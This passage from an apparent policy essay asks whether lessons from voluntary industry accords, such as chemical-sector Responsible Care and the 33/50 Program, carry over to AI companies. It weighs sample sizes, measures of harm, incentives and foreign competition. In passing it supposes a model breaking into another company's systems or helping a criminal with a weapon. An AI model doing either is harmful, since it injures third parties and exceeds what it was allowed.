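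Governments can offer rewards as well as threats. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which a firm certified as "clean" can effectively delay inspections and fines. An AI company might value a similar reward, such as a faster federal review of its next model, but the reward would be dangerous if the certificate were easy to get.

Precise promises help, though perhaps less than one would expect. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports on Darnall and Sides's pooled analysis of nine studies, in which voluntary programmes fell short of expectations. The article also advises that specific, challenging goals lead to better performance. But the US government's 33/50 Program had very specific goals, a 33% cut in certain toxic releases by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995. Researchers still disagree about whether it worked, partly because emissions were already falling before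 firms joined.

### Does this apply to AI companies?

The most obvious difference is the number of firms. A small group can cooperate more easily, because each member can watch the others and has more to lose if the group fails. King and Lenox thought small numbers helped the nuclear institute, but they also noted that regulation had reduced competition among its members. A nuclear operator usually gained nothing from trouble at a plant in another state, whereas an AI developer may gain customers when a rival has to withdraw a model.

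Effects are also much harder to measure in small samples. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 23,780 observations, each of one plant in one year. Six AI companies followed for five years would provide 30. If those companies had serious accidents at the highest rate estimated for chemical plants, we would expect about 1.3 accidents without an accord and 0.4 with one. Even this 69% reduction would be indistinguishable from chance. Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, but those counts depend more on how closely a company looks for them.

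The chemical studies also needed ten years or more of data, during which many plants kept making the same products. AI developers replace their best models within months. If a company's 2028 model causes fewer incidents than its 2026 model, the reason could be a better monitor, a better training method or a different set of customers. But a company makes a new decision about testing and safeguards with each release, and researchers could follow those decisions long before they had enough accidents to count.

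AI has no common measure of harm comparable to pounds of toxic waste. King and Lenox could compare firms because the law made all of them report the same 246 chemicals, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. The incident reports that state laws require may help a little, but they allow comparison only if companies define incidents in the same way and disclose how much people use their models, so that incident rates can be calculated.

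The contrast between accidents and pollution may be the most useful guide to what an AI accord could improve. A model that breaks into another company's systems is like an explosion at a chemical plant, because the developer faces lawsuits, investigations and embarrassing headlines. An accord that makes directors read reports about such failures could help if the directors had been neglecting them. But they were probably already paying attention after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, so there may have been less neglect to correct.

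Other risks are more like toxic emissions. If a model gives a criminal some help with a weapon, investigators may never trace that help to the developer, and the victims are unlikely to be the developer's customers. Safeguards also cost money and may annoy legitimate users. The chemical industry's experience suggests that companies will do less about such risks under an accord without penalties. This is an analogy rather than a measurement, and some AI companies may care more about these risks than chemical firms cared about their emissions.

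Foreign competition is another difference, and the older studies provide little evidence about its effects. Members and non-members of Responsible Care both operated in the United States and faced similar competition from abroad. Nuclear plants sold electricity to customers who could not buy it from China. If an American AI developer delays a model for safety reasons, some of its customers can switch to a Chinese one, so measures that cause delays will be harder to sustain than they were in nuclear power. Board committees and yearly audits need not cause delays, so they avoid this problem.

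Industry programmes can also spread abroad. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care. No one had yet shown that it reduced accidents, and that same year King and Lenox published their evidence that American members were cleaning up no faster than other firms.
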